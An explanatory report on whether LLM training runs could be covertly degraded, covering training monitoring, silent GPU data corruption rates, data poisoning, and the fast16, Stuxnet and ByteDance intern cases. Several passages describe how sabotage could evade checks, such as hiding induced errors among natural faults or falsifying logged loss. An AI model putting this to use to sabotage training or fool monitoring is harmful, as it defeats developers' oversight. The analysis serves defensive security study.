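# Covert degradation of neural network training: is it feasible, and would it be detected?

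## What does it mean to degrade a training run covertly?

Covert degradation means deliberately making a trained model worse while the training run appears normal to its operators. The developer spends the full budget and unknowingly gets a weaker model than it should have. The malware Stuxnet and fast16 carried out this general sort of sabotage before large language models existed. Whether it could work against a large language model depends on how companies train these models and what engineers monitor during a run.

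### The training loop

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The larger of the two coding models described in Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) has 225.8 billion weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps. In each step, the computers take a batch of text and calculate the probability that the current weights give to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over the batch, of the negative logarithm of those probabilities. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction.

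The computers then work backwards through the calculation to get the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Engineers plot the gradient's overall size, called the gradient norm, $\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, beside the loss. A rule called the optimizer converts the gradient into an update $u_t$ and changes the weights to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t u_t$, where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far they move. Most optimizers also keep a running average of recent gradients, so one bad gradient affects several later updates too. Poolside pre-trained its smaller model on more than 30 trillion tokens at 24 million per step, which is on the order of a million steps.

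*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty GPU arithmetic, points out that in a long run a single wrong value passes into every later step, because each step starts from the weights the previous one left. This is often less harmful than it sounds, because later batches keep pulling the weights towards a lower loss. An error can permanently change the weights without making the model any worse.

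### Thousands of machines and short numbers

No single chip could finish this work in a useful time. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (the processors that do most AI arithmetic) over 54 days, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), and ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288. Engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Under tensor parallelism a group of chips shares the arithmetic of one layer of the model, and under pipeline parallelism different chips hold successive layers. Data parallelism sits on top of both: several complete copies of the model, called data-parallel replicas, process different text and then average their gradients,

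$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r .$$

Every replica applies the same averaged gradient, so the copies should stay identical to the last bit.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that communication between machines can quickly spread one corrupted value across the whole cluster. Averaging gradients across replicas also dilutes errors. With a hundred replicas, a modest error in one replica's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size, although an enormous one can still outweigh the other ninety-nine gradients.

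Large runs also gain speed by storing numbers in fewer bits. Most of their arithmetic uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits, which set a number's scale, and 7 fraction bits, which set its precision. The next value after 1 that bfloat16 can hold is 1.0078. Because this is so coarse, Poolside keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, but it does most other computation in bfloat16. Lei and colleagues describe even 8-bit formats as standard now. Rounding makes every run slightly noisy, so a small discrepancy is not by itself a sign of trouble.

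Numerical error can also harm training without an attacker. Poolside's larger run summed certain output-layer gradients in bfloat16. As the model's activations grew, this sum became the main source of numerical error and destabilised training until the engineers moved it to 32 bits.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state, from which training can resume. Large runs need checkpoints because hardware fails often. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on some 16,000 GPUs. Poolside's software automatically detects a hang or a lost machine, replaces the affected workers and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

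The same mechanism limits what a saboteur can achieve if engineers find the damage early, because they can remove the cause and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the damage began. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour and discovers a fault three hours after it began, the run loses at most four hours, or about 0.3% of a 54-day schedule, and the fault does not affect the final model.

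Rollback needs a clean checkpoint, though, and someone has to know which one is clean. A fault that has been active for weeks is present in every checkpoint saved in that time. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, roughly estimates that a GPU that miscalculates every time pollutes at most one checkpoint and requires repeating 0.011% of the run. For a fault that shows only about once in 10,000 steps, the estimate rises to ten or more polluted checkpoints and 1.51% of the run.

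They call their figures optimistic, but even a loss several times larger than 1.51% would be tolerable. Diagnosis is a bigger problem, because they estimate that finding that rare fault by rerunning the software in the usual way would take about 2.9 times the computing power of the entire training run.

### What separates degradation from other attacks

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies information security's traditional distinction between confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI developers. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the developer's own copy intact. Knocking out a data centre breaches availability, and the operators know within minutes. Covert degradation breaches integrity, because the run finishes but the result is not what the developer set out to make.

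Backdoors also attack integrity. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase occurs in the input. The model performs normally on all other inputs, because it needs good general performance to be deployed. Degradation makes the model worse at most things, with no trigger or hidden behaviour. The damage shows up in every test, but the developer may not recognise it as damage.

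Degrading a model probably also takes more poisoned data than planting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That figure should not carry over to degradation, because a rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, while an attempt to lower general ability has to overcome trillions of ordinary tokens that improve it.

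Banerjee and Aarne call attacks that reduce capability "model sabotage" and those that insert backdoors or hidden loyalties "model subversion". They judge sabotage easier to detect, since performance monitoring and benchmarks should expose it. In their best example, an attacker adds random noise to the weights, and the resulting jump in loss is obvious because it can be compared with the logged losses of earlier checkpoints.

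Damage that starts with the first step, or builds up slowly, allows no such comparison. The developer would want a reference run, a clean training run of the same model, but at the largest scale that costs as much as the run under suspicion. Developers usually make do with forecasts from smaller experiments. Banerjee and Aarne also leave bugs planted in training infrastructure outside their scope, while calling them "quite plausible", so their confidence about detection does not cover one of the more worrying routes.

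Sabotage that only slows a run down is related to covert degradation but distinct from it, because the developer still gets the intended model given enough time. A drop in tokens processed per second is also among the easiest things for operators to see.

### Routes in, and checks along the way

An attacker could try to make the arithmetic wrong. Hardware sometimes does this on its own, producing a wrong result without raising an error signal. This is called silent data corruption (SDC), and it is a known problem in large runs. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this defect. They found that the training loss could stay nearly identical to a healthy machine's while the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. An attacker would have to induce such errors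 or exploit those that already occur.

An attacker could also tamper with the training software, so that the chips correctly execute faulty code. Accidental bugs of this kind are fairly common. Poolside found that its checkpointing code had silently inserted an extra number conversion, which left one replica with 64-bit optimizer settings while the others used 32-bit ones, and the replicas slowly drifted apart. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training a 3-billion-parameter model, mentions a parallelism bug that "quietly sabotages your training". To plant such a bug, an attacker would need a way to change the code that the developer runs, as an employee, an intruder or a supplier.

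The remaining route is to corrupt the training data while leaving the hardware and code intact. Researchers call this indiscriminate data poisoning when the aim is to lower a model's general performance. Poolside sampled its training text from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, much of it from the web and public code repositories, which is too much for people to read. An outsider can publish a web page without access to the company but can't control whether it survives filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne describe the approach as "spray and pray". For its smaller model, Poolside discarded 25.8% of web samples based on a quality score. Later stages of training use smaller, mostly private datasets, which an attacker would need inside access to corrupt.

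Developers have four kinds of check against all this:

- **Run-time signals** are the quantities that engineers watch as training proceeds, mainly the loss and the gradient norm. A loss spike, a sudden rise above the recent range, is the classic alarm. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, shows how software can act on such signals: it flags a suspicious update and recomputes the latest step. He tested this on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.
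- **Redundant computation** does some of the work twice and compares. Poolside periodically computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each replica's weights and checks that all of them match. Deterministic replay repeats a computation with identical inputs and settings, so that any difference in output signals a fault. Checksum detection tests a matrix product by computing its row sums by a second and cheaper path, using the identity $(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.
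- **Fleet screening** tests machines before, between or during jobs. The cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues has each machine do a small training run and compares the output with known correct values.
- **Evaluations** measure what the model can do, on benchmarks, during training or after it.

These checks don't all detect the same faults. Replay and checksums establish that the machines did the arithmetic correctly, but they don't detect poisoned text, because a healthy GPU given the same bad batch returns the same answer. Fleet screening can find a bad chip but not a fault in the code of the real job. A weaker model should score lower on evaluations whatever the cause, but detecting the drop requires some idea of what the score ought to have been.

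### Large enough, and for long enough

An attack matters only if the damage is large enough to be worth causing and lasts long enough before somebody finds it or further training undoes it. One way to measure the damage is by how much extra training would make up for it. If sabotage set a 54-day run back by the equivalent of 5% of its training, the developer could recover the loss with less than three more days on the same machines, and few attackers would accept much risk for that. More of them might accept it to cause a loss equivalent to half the run, which would take 27 more days to recover.

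The two requirements are in tension, as a case at Poolside shows. During one run, a single machine began producing corrupted arithmetic, and the gradient norm for the whole model jumped to around a million. Engineers found and isolated the machine, and training continued after a short correction period.

The same machine had taken part in earlier runs, where the values passing through it were smaller and it caused only subtle symptoms. The fault persisted in those runs, but Poolside does not report that it made the models worse. A successful saboteur would need an effect too small to set off an alarm on any given day but large enough to add up to serious damage over weeks.

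### Detecting a fault and attributing it

Engineers may notice that a training run is damaged without recognizing an attack. Zheng and colleagues describe how engineers at ByteDance respond when a defective GPU disrupts a run. Because hardware faults are rare, the engineers first suspect a bug in the training code or an instability in the model's design, and they can spend days or weeks investigating the software. They often identify the hardware as the cause only after ruling out everything else. Sometimes a miscalculation in one operation misleads them by making the program crash later, in a line of code that is correct.

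One of their cases shows this reasoning succeeding. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The first two had loss spikes, the third and fourth ran normally, and four of the later ones spiked at quite different steps. A bug in the code would usually cause spikes at the same step each time, so the irregular timing made the engineers suspect the hardware, and they took the affected machines offline to confirm it.

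ByteDance's diagnosis system has dealt with 40 such incidents. Noticing that something is wrong and finding the cause are separate steps. Deciding that somebody introduced the cause deliberately is a third, and nothing in the ordinary procedure leads to it. In the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, about 40% of the faults surfaced around a year after deployment, which the manufacturer's analysis attributed to electrical wear. An engineer who traces a spike to a year-old chip therefore has a good innocent explanation and little reason to look for another.

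For the model itself, it may not matter whether a fault was accidental or deliberate. Lei and colleagues' system reports the faulty device so that operators can restart from the previous checkpoint, which repairs the run in either case, provided the fault was in that device. If the cause is in the code or the data, the damage comes back on the new machine, and the engineers will learn that they replaced the wrong part only if the effect is large enough to notice again.

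## Has anyone covertly corrupted a computation before?

Yes, this has happened at least twice, and a government was probably responsible both times. In the 2000s the malware fast16 falsified the results of physics simulations, and Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. There is no public case of anyone doing the same to a large AI model. The closest case is a dispute between ByteDance and a former intern, who has admitted interfering with a colleague's work but may not have degraded any model.

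### fast16: wrong answers from a physics simulator

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, made the fast16 malware public in April 2026 in *fast16* (2026). Timestamps in the main files date from July and August 2005. The malware consisted of a program that installed itself on Windows machines and a driver that sat between the disk and the rest of the operating system. When Windows loaded another program, the driver compared the program's code with 101 patterns and, where it found a match, changed the instructions on their way into memory, leaving the file on the disk unchanged.

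SentinelLABS ran the patterns over a large collection of software from the period to find which programs they matched. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were mostly precision tools for engineering and physics. Much of the injected code was the ordinary kind that malware uses to take control of a program, but one block only did arithmetic on the program's results. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) followed in May and confirmed that two of the targets were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial packages that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials.

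Fast16 altered results only when the user was simulating high explosives, the simulation was well under way, and the density of the simulated material had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion device. Someone simulating a car crash on an infected machine would have got correct answers, and so would someone checking the installation against a routine test problem.

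Past the threshold, the error grew gradually. In LS-DYNA the malware scaled down the calculated stresses, which represent the pressure in the material, along a slope that would reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If the slope is a straight line, the fraction of the true pressure that remained at density $\rho$ was

$$f(\rho) = 1 - 0.99\,\frac{\rho - 30}{30}.$$

The pressure would therefore read about 3% low at a density of 31 and 10% low at 33, with no sudden jump. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April 2026, found the same general shape in the arithmetic block. Values passed through unchanged up to a point, then fell along a line, then stayed flat. Once the code had fixed this curve, it no longer adjusted the curve to the simulation. Another mechanism Symantec describes was much cruder and cut output values to a tenth.

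SentinelLABS points out that repeating a suspect calculation on another computer would have exposed the sabotage, but that fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network. The second computer would then have given the same wrong result. An identical error in every copy of a computation is called a common-mode error, and it could also go unnoticed in training runs that are checked by comparing machines. According to Symantec, the malware's makers built it not to spread beyond the target's network, which presumably helped keep it hidden.

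### Did the engineers notice?

The best clue is in the 101 patterns, which fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software. Symantec noticed that a group for an older version seemed to have been added after the group for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers saw strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, which the attackers then had to cover as well. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's Vikram Thakur raised the possibility that the attackers were receiving intelligence whenever the engineers switched versions.

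This evidence is suggestive but weak. It depends on the assumption that the groups appear in the file in the order the attackers wrote them, and a laboratory can have ordinary reasons for returning to an older version, such as compatibility with its existing input files. Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal. It also gives a separate reason to think that an expert could have spotted something, because the malware changed only a few output values and other quantities that depend on them would no longer have agreed.

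If the engineers did notice, they apparently suspected the software package rather than an intruder. ByteDance's engineers had a similar first reaction to their defective GPUs. Thakur says that in 2005 people still mostly trusted computers.

Nobody outside the target knows what fast16 achieved, and analysts disagree about which way it misled the engineers. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the engineers would have seen too little pressure and concluded that sound designs were failing. They might then have wasted months correcting a problem that did not exist. But when Symantec tested the LS-DYNA tampering, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, which could make a bad design look good. Reversemode, writing before anyone had confirmed the target, guessed that engineers would overestimate a material's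 strength. Symantec leaves the question open and says only that any of these outcomes would have caused delay.

Albright also thinks that engineers would not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. By the formula above, the reduction passes 5% at a density of about 31.5, so a simulation that went well beyond that density would have produced larger errors than he considers inconspicuous. Fast16 may well have been a nuisance that its victims noticed but could not explain.

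### One campaign or two?

SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet. Kim Zetter, the journalist who writes Zero Day, argues that the two date from the same period. Stuxnet's developers registered domains for it in November 2005, tested it in the United States in early 2006, and had it installed in Iran in the autumn of 2007. There is a five-year gap only if one counts to 2010, when Stuxnet was discovered. She believes both were part of one campaign by the United States and its allies to slow Iran's nuclear programme.

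Her chronology is convincing, but the evidence for who was targeted and who made the malware is weaker. Albright considers Iran the likely target because of the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium, though he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The main evidence for who made fast16 is a file leaked in 2017 by the Shadow Brokers, a group that published stolen tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a target's machine, and its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The entry indicates that the NSA knew of fast16 and regarded it as friendly, but an ally could equally have written it.

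Fast16 also went without a public explanation for some 21 years after its code was compiled. Somebody uploaded a sample in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019, but he and Vitaly Kamluk worked out its purpose only years later, with the help of AI. At the time of their report, a single engine flagged the file as malicious, with limited confidence. Because such an operation can stay unknown for so long, the absence of a known case in AI training is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

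### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, through the computers that controlled them. It raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while feeding operators false data that showed everything working normally. Zero Day describes the intended damage as incremental, so that Iran would keep losing production and its engineers could not pinpoint the cause.

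Stuxnet went undetected for three years. It was discovered mainly because it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash, not because of the centrifuges it broke. Even after its discovery, it continued to harm Iran because engineers had to wonder whether each new glitch was sabotage.

Both operations corrupted the means of checking as well as their target. Stuxnet falsified the gauge readings, and fast16 infected the second computer. In a training run, the equivalent gauges are the loss and the gradient norm, which the training software itself calculates and records.

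### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged the training of ByteDance's large language model, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and costing the company millions of dollars. ByteDance replied that it had dismissed an intern in August but that these figures were "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company said the intern had maliciously interfered with a research project of its commercial technology team, but that its official projects and large language models were unaffected.

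The company gave more detail in an internal notice that November, according to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. According to the notice, in June and July 2024 the intern, Tian Keyu, was unhappy with how his team divided its resources, and he wrote and altered code to attack the team's training jobs, which wasted computing resources. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. It sought 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, as TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported.

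UDN also relayed a press report of something much closer to covert degradation. According to that report, the intern put destructive code into a shared model, which made training results fluctuate and never reach the expected quality, and the engineering team responsible could not find the cause. None of the coverage attributes this detail to ByteDance's official statements or to the court. The notice accused Tian of wasting resources, which could have happened with or without erratic results.

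Tian's account has changed. In 2024, according to a ByteDance insider whom UDN cites, he denied the attack, blamed another intern and reported the rumours to the police. In October 2026, according to a summary in ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, he admitted to Bloomberg that he had done wrong. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and described this as tit for tat. The court found that he had breached his contract, stripped him of all his wages and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages ByteDance had claimed.

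If Tian's version is complete, this was not covert degradation, because the owner of a killed program soon sees that it has stopped, even if he doesn't know who stopped it. If the 2024 press report is right, an insider made training unreliable for weeks and specialists failed to explain why, which would make this the first known case of its kind. A finding of breach of contract fits either version. At a minimum, an intern at a leading AI company was able to interfere with other people's computing jobs. He was also a capable researcher and the first author of a paper that won a best-paper award that same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

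A second case from Beijing involved overt destruction. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to an old server cluster, which his department had been told to stop using, and started deleting another department's files. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an outside acquaintance's models on his employer's hardware. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time 89 terabytes of training material and model files had been deleted and training had stopped. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

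Both men wanted computing power, which is scarce in any AI company. Even without a foreign government's backing, an insider can therefore have a reason to interfere with a colleague's run, though someone who wants computing power would more naturally stop the run than quietly spoil it.

### How far does the analogy hold?

An engineer with an independent gauge can check whether a centrifuge is running at its design speed. A training run has no equivalent check, because nobody knows in advance which weights a correct run should produce or exactly what the loss should be at a given step. This helps an attacker, because people may blame a weak model on a poor design choice.

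Simulations are more like training than they first appear. The equations have a correct solution, which another program could calculate, but an engineer simulates a new design because he doesn't know the answer. Albright believes that Iran's weapons work continued after 2005 on a small scale, with computer simulations and no physical tests. If so, the engineers had little evidence from outside the computer that could contradict a false result. The programme had also run into design problems before 2003, so a failed simulation had an innocent explanation. AI developers have plenty of innocent explanations too when a training run goes badly.

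A clearer difference is how much computing an independent check takes. Running one simulation on one clean computer from outside the network would have exposed fast16. Repeating Llama 3's training in full would tie up some 16,000 GPUs for many weeks, so a developer can realistically repeat only small pieces of the work. Those pieces have correct answers, so the lack of a known answer for the whole run helps an attacker who alters the code or the data much more than one who corrupts the arithmetic.

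A small error could also do far more damage in the calculations Fast16 targeted than it is likely to do in a long training run. The engineers wanted to know whether the core would reach supercriticality, the state in which a chain reaction grows. Near that threshold, an error of a few per cent in the pressure can change the answer from yes to no. Language models have no such threshold, so an error of similar size in some gradients would probably make the model only slightly worse, and later batches might undo even that. An attacker would need a larger or more persistent error, which would be easier for the developer to notice.

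The small experiments that developers run before the main training run are an exception. Developers use them to settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new optimizer beats the old one, and a modest falsification could lead them to the wrong choice. The final run would then have no faults, but the model would still be worse than it should have been. The project that ByteDance accused Tian of attacking was also a research project, although nobody has alleged that he was trying to change its conclusions.

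The analogy with Stuxnet is weakest on recovery, because a developer can restore a model from a checkpoint saved before the tampering began, whereas a wrecked centrifuge can't be restored. Fast16 is a better comparison because its victims could in principle have removed the malware and rerun their simulations. The harm was the lost time and any decisions they had made based on false results.

Training also leaves a record of every step, which can help the defender. But an intruder who can change the training code might be able to falsify that record, as the readings at Natanz were falsified. Checkpoints are harder to fake, because an engineer can load one on a clean machine and measure its loss on text that the model has not seen. If the result disagrees with the log, one of them is wrong. If they agree, the logged loss was accurate, but it may still be higher than a clean run would have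 reached.

Sabotage this precise also takes a lot of maintenance. Fast16's makers had to support as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and Thakur called the human effort behind the operation "massive". Training software changes faster than that simulation software did. Poolside, for example, altered the number format of one calculation after its larger run became unstable, and a change like that could break or expose carefully fitted tampering. An outsider would need a steady supply of information to keep up with such changes, whereas an employee would see them as they happened.

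## How often does hardware silently corrupt training by itself?

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs probably produces a silent error about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 19 hours. These figures come from 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, and two sets of figures from Meta are roughly consistent with them. A small number of defective chips cause most of the errors, and most errors cause no visible failure.

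### Why a chip gets a sum wrong

Two papers in 2021 showed that processors can pass their factory tests and still silently miscalculate, which engineers had long assumed did not happen. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines for silent errors and found hundreds of faulty CPUs, on the order of one in a thousand. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues (2021) described the same problem at Google, whose engineers called the faulty cores "mercurial". Google did not disclose its exact rate, but a passage of the paper reproduced in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) puts it at a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

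Some of these faults date from the chip's design or manufacture. For example, a signal may arrive slightly late and flip a bit, or some transistors may need a different voltage from the rest. Other chips have weak transistors that pass factory tests but fail after weeks or months of use. Chips also age, and the most heavily used parts can wear out first. Training large models puts heavy demands on chips, and according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, it can activate hidden defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of their defective machines initially passed the cloud provider's checks but began to fail them after being used for training.

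Many defects appear only with particular inputs. Facebook's engineers traced a database's lost files to core 59 of one CPU. When a program on that core calculated the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, it got 0 instead of 156, although it calculated $1.1^{52}$ and $1.1^{78}$ correctly. The software used this calculation to find file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. The machine's logs showed no sign of trouble, and a test that used other numbers would have missed the defect.

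One of Google's cores made a consistent mistake when encrypting data. The same core could decrypt the data correctly, but any other core produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted on the same core would therefore have missed the error.

Memory's standard defence against errors is error-correcting code (ECC). The hardware stores a few check bits calculated from each number, then recalculates them when it reads the number back. A mismatch means that a stored bit has flipped. But ECC protects a number only once the hardware stores it. Dixit and colleagues imagine a CPU that multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5. The memory would store 5 with check bits that match 5, so the check would pass. Arithmetic units mostly lack comparable protection. Network links have several layers of it, which may be why Lei and colleagues found no silent errors from communication between GPUs.

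### Twenty-three defective GPUs

In July 2026, ByteDance engineers and their academic collaborators published two studies of silent errors in GPUs. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults. About 25% of the faults appeared during burn-in, the testing ByteDance does before putting a GPU into service. Another 25% appeared within the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% at around a year. These shares are roughly six, six, two and nine GPUs, so another sample could easily give different proportions. Even so, about 17 of the 23 passed burn-in, so testing new hardware once is probably not enough. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time.

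Ten of the 23 GPUs first failed in offline tests that ran real training workloads and checked the numbers. The other 13 were found when they disrupted live training. Some crashed the program, for instance by miscounting tokens so that two arrays no longer matched in size. Others caused abnormal behaviour, such as a loss spike, and the run continued until engineers stopped it.

Zheng and colleagues' categories for the first symptom include "suboptimal convergence", meaning that the model learned less well than it should have. Covert degradation would look much the same, so at least some natural faults already resemble it. But the sample is skewed towards faults that somebody could notice, because a GPU that made training slightly worse and never failed an offline test would not be among the 23.

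The GPUs also failed at very different rates. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had raised the alarm on each GPU, the result was wrong in anywhere from 100% of the repeats to one in a hundred million. At the low end they must have been repeating something much shorter than a training step, since a hundred million steps would take about three years even at one second each.

Four of the 23 GPUs first produced errors in plain matrix multiplication, and Zheng and colleagues tested these in several number formats. All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16, the format used for most training computation, but made errors in other formats, mainly 32-bit and 64-bit ones. The suggested reason is that higher-precision circuits are larger and so have more parts that can fail.

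However, Lei and colleagues found a GPU with nearly the opposite fault. Its specialised matrix unit made errors when multiplying bfloat16 inputs, while its ordinary cores did the same calculations correctly. Four GPUs are too few to show that bfloat16 arithmetic is safe.

### Thirty-five million GPU-hours

Lei and colleagues avoided much of the bias towards noticeable faults by checking calculations during ByteDance's real training jobs. In 35 million GPU-hours they found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. The other 15 would have gone unnoticed without these checks. All 13 GPUs had already passed ByteDance's stress tests.

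Every incident came from a permanent fault, meaning the same GPU could produce the error again. The researchers found no one-off errors of the kind that cosmic rays and other outside disturbances can cause on healthy chips. A permanent fault can still be intermittent. On one faulty GPU, the researchers trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times, which gave an estimated error rate of two in a billion. The errors were huge. Where the correct answer was $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

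The time between errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

Lei and colleagues may still have missed some errors, because their system checked only a sample of certain calculations and did not cover every part of the model. Other methods, such as repeating whole jobs, found only one more faulty GPU. The system also raised 21 weaker warnings, and the team traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU over a month, and no diagnostic tool could reproduce its fault.

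### Can memory be the source?

The two ByteDance studies disagree about memory. Zheng and colleagues write that ECC protects the memory and that memory was not the source of the errors they studied. Lei and colleagues found one GPU with faulty memory. It stored an intermediate result during the forward pass, and when it read the result back during the backward pass, one bit had flipped and ECC had not reported anything.

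Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the number of errors ECC reported and the number of silent errors. ECC reports therefore don't help find silent errors, but this result doesn't rule out memory as the source, because a fault that ECC misses would also leave the count unchanged. Their other experiments suggest that arithmetic faults caused the errors in many of the GPUs. Memory is probably an occasional source, and Lei and colleagues found that it was the source in one of the eight faulty machines they analysed in detail.

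Memory failures are common but usually noticeable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to training on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Faulty GPU main memory caused 155 of them, more than any other component. Numerical errors and silent corruption together caused 37.

### Working out the rate

Before 2026, estimates of how often silent errors occur usually relied on two remarks in company reports. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption. It grouped silent corruption with suspected hardware problems, so those six may not all be confirmed. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that "we can expect" silent errors to affect training every week or two. Altenbernd and Zheng et al. both repeat this as something Google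 observed, although Google stated it only as an expectation. Google did not say how many chips it was using, so nobody can convert its figure to a rate per chip.

Lei and colleagues' count does allow a rate. Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by 18 incidents gives one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The number to expect on $G$ GPUs running for $t$ hours is then

$$N = \frac{G\,t}{1.9 \times 10^{6}} .$$

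Meta's numbers allow the same calculation. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours. Salpekar and colleagues do not give the length of their run, but they report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days, or 57 million GPU-hours.

| Source | Events | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
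|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 interruptions | 3.5 million | 15 days | 35 hours |
| Lei and colleagues | 18 incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 interruptions | about 1.5 million | 6 days | 15 hours |

The rates are close, but Meta counted errors that interrupted a run, while most of ByteDance's incidents interrupted nothing. If only one silent error in six interrupted a run at Meta too, there would have been about 36 silent errors during Llama 3's 54 days. But ByteDance's interruptions were much rarer than Meta's, at one per 12 million GPU-hours, so the companies' hardware or their standards for stopping a run must differ. This estimate for Meta is therefore little more than a guess.

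Event counts also don't show how few machines are responsible. Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers. How quickly a developer removes bad machines therefore has a large effect on its incident rate. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as it removed faulty GPUs. If the GPU-hours were spread evenly, the average time between incidents on 10,000 GPUs rose from under six days to more than 14.

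The improvement may not last, because about nine of Zheng and colleagues' 23 faults appeared at around a year. Running 35 million GPU-hours on 10,000 GPUs takes less than five months. Lei and colleagues' deployment was therefore too short to include most age-related faults, unless many of the GPUs were already old.

### Cover for an attacker, and a reason to look

An attacker could hide induced errors among these natural ones. At ByteDance's rate, a 54-day run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 67 natural incidents, and chance alone could easily make the count 59 or 75, so nobody could detect a few induced errors from the total.

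The location of the errors would be more informative. Natural faults belong to particular devices and stop affecting the run when engineers remove those devices. It would be strange if errors kept appearing on one GPU after another and each GPU then tested clean. A single such case proves little, since some faulty GPUs also pass their tests, so someone would have to compare records of many incidents to see the pattern. An attacker could avoid this pattern by causing few errors, but the damage would then probably be no worse than what large training runs already suffer from faulty hardware.

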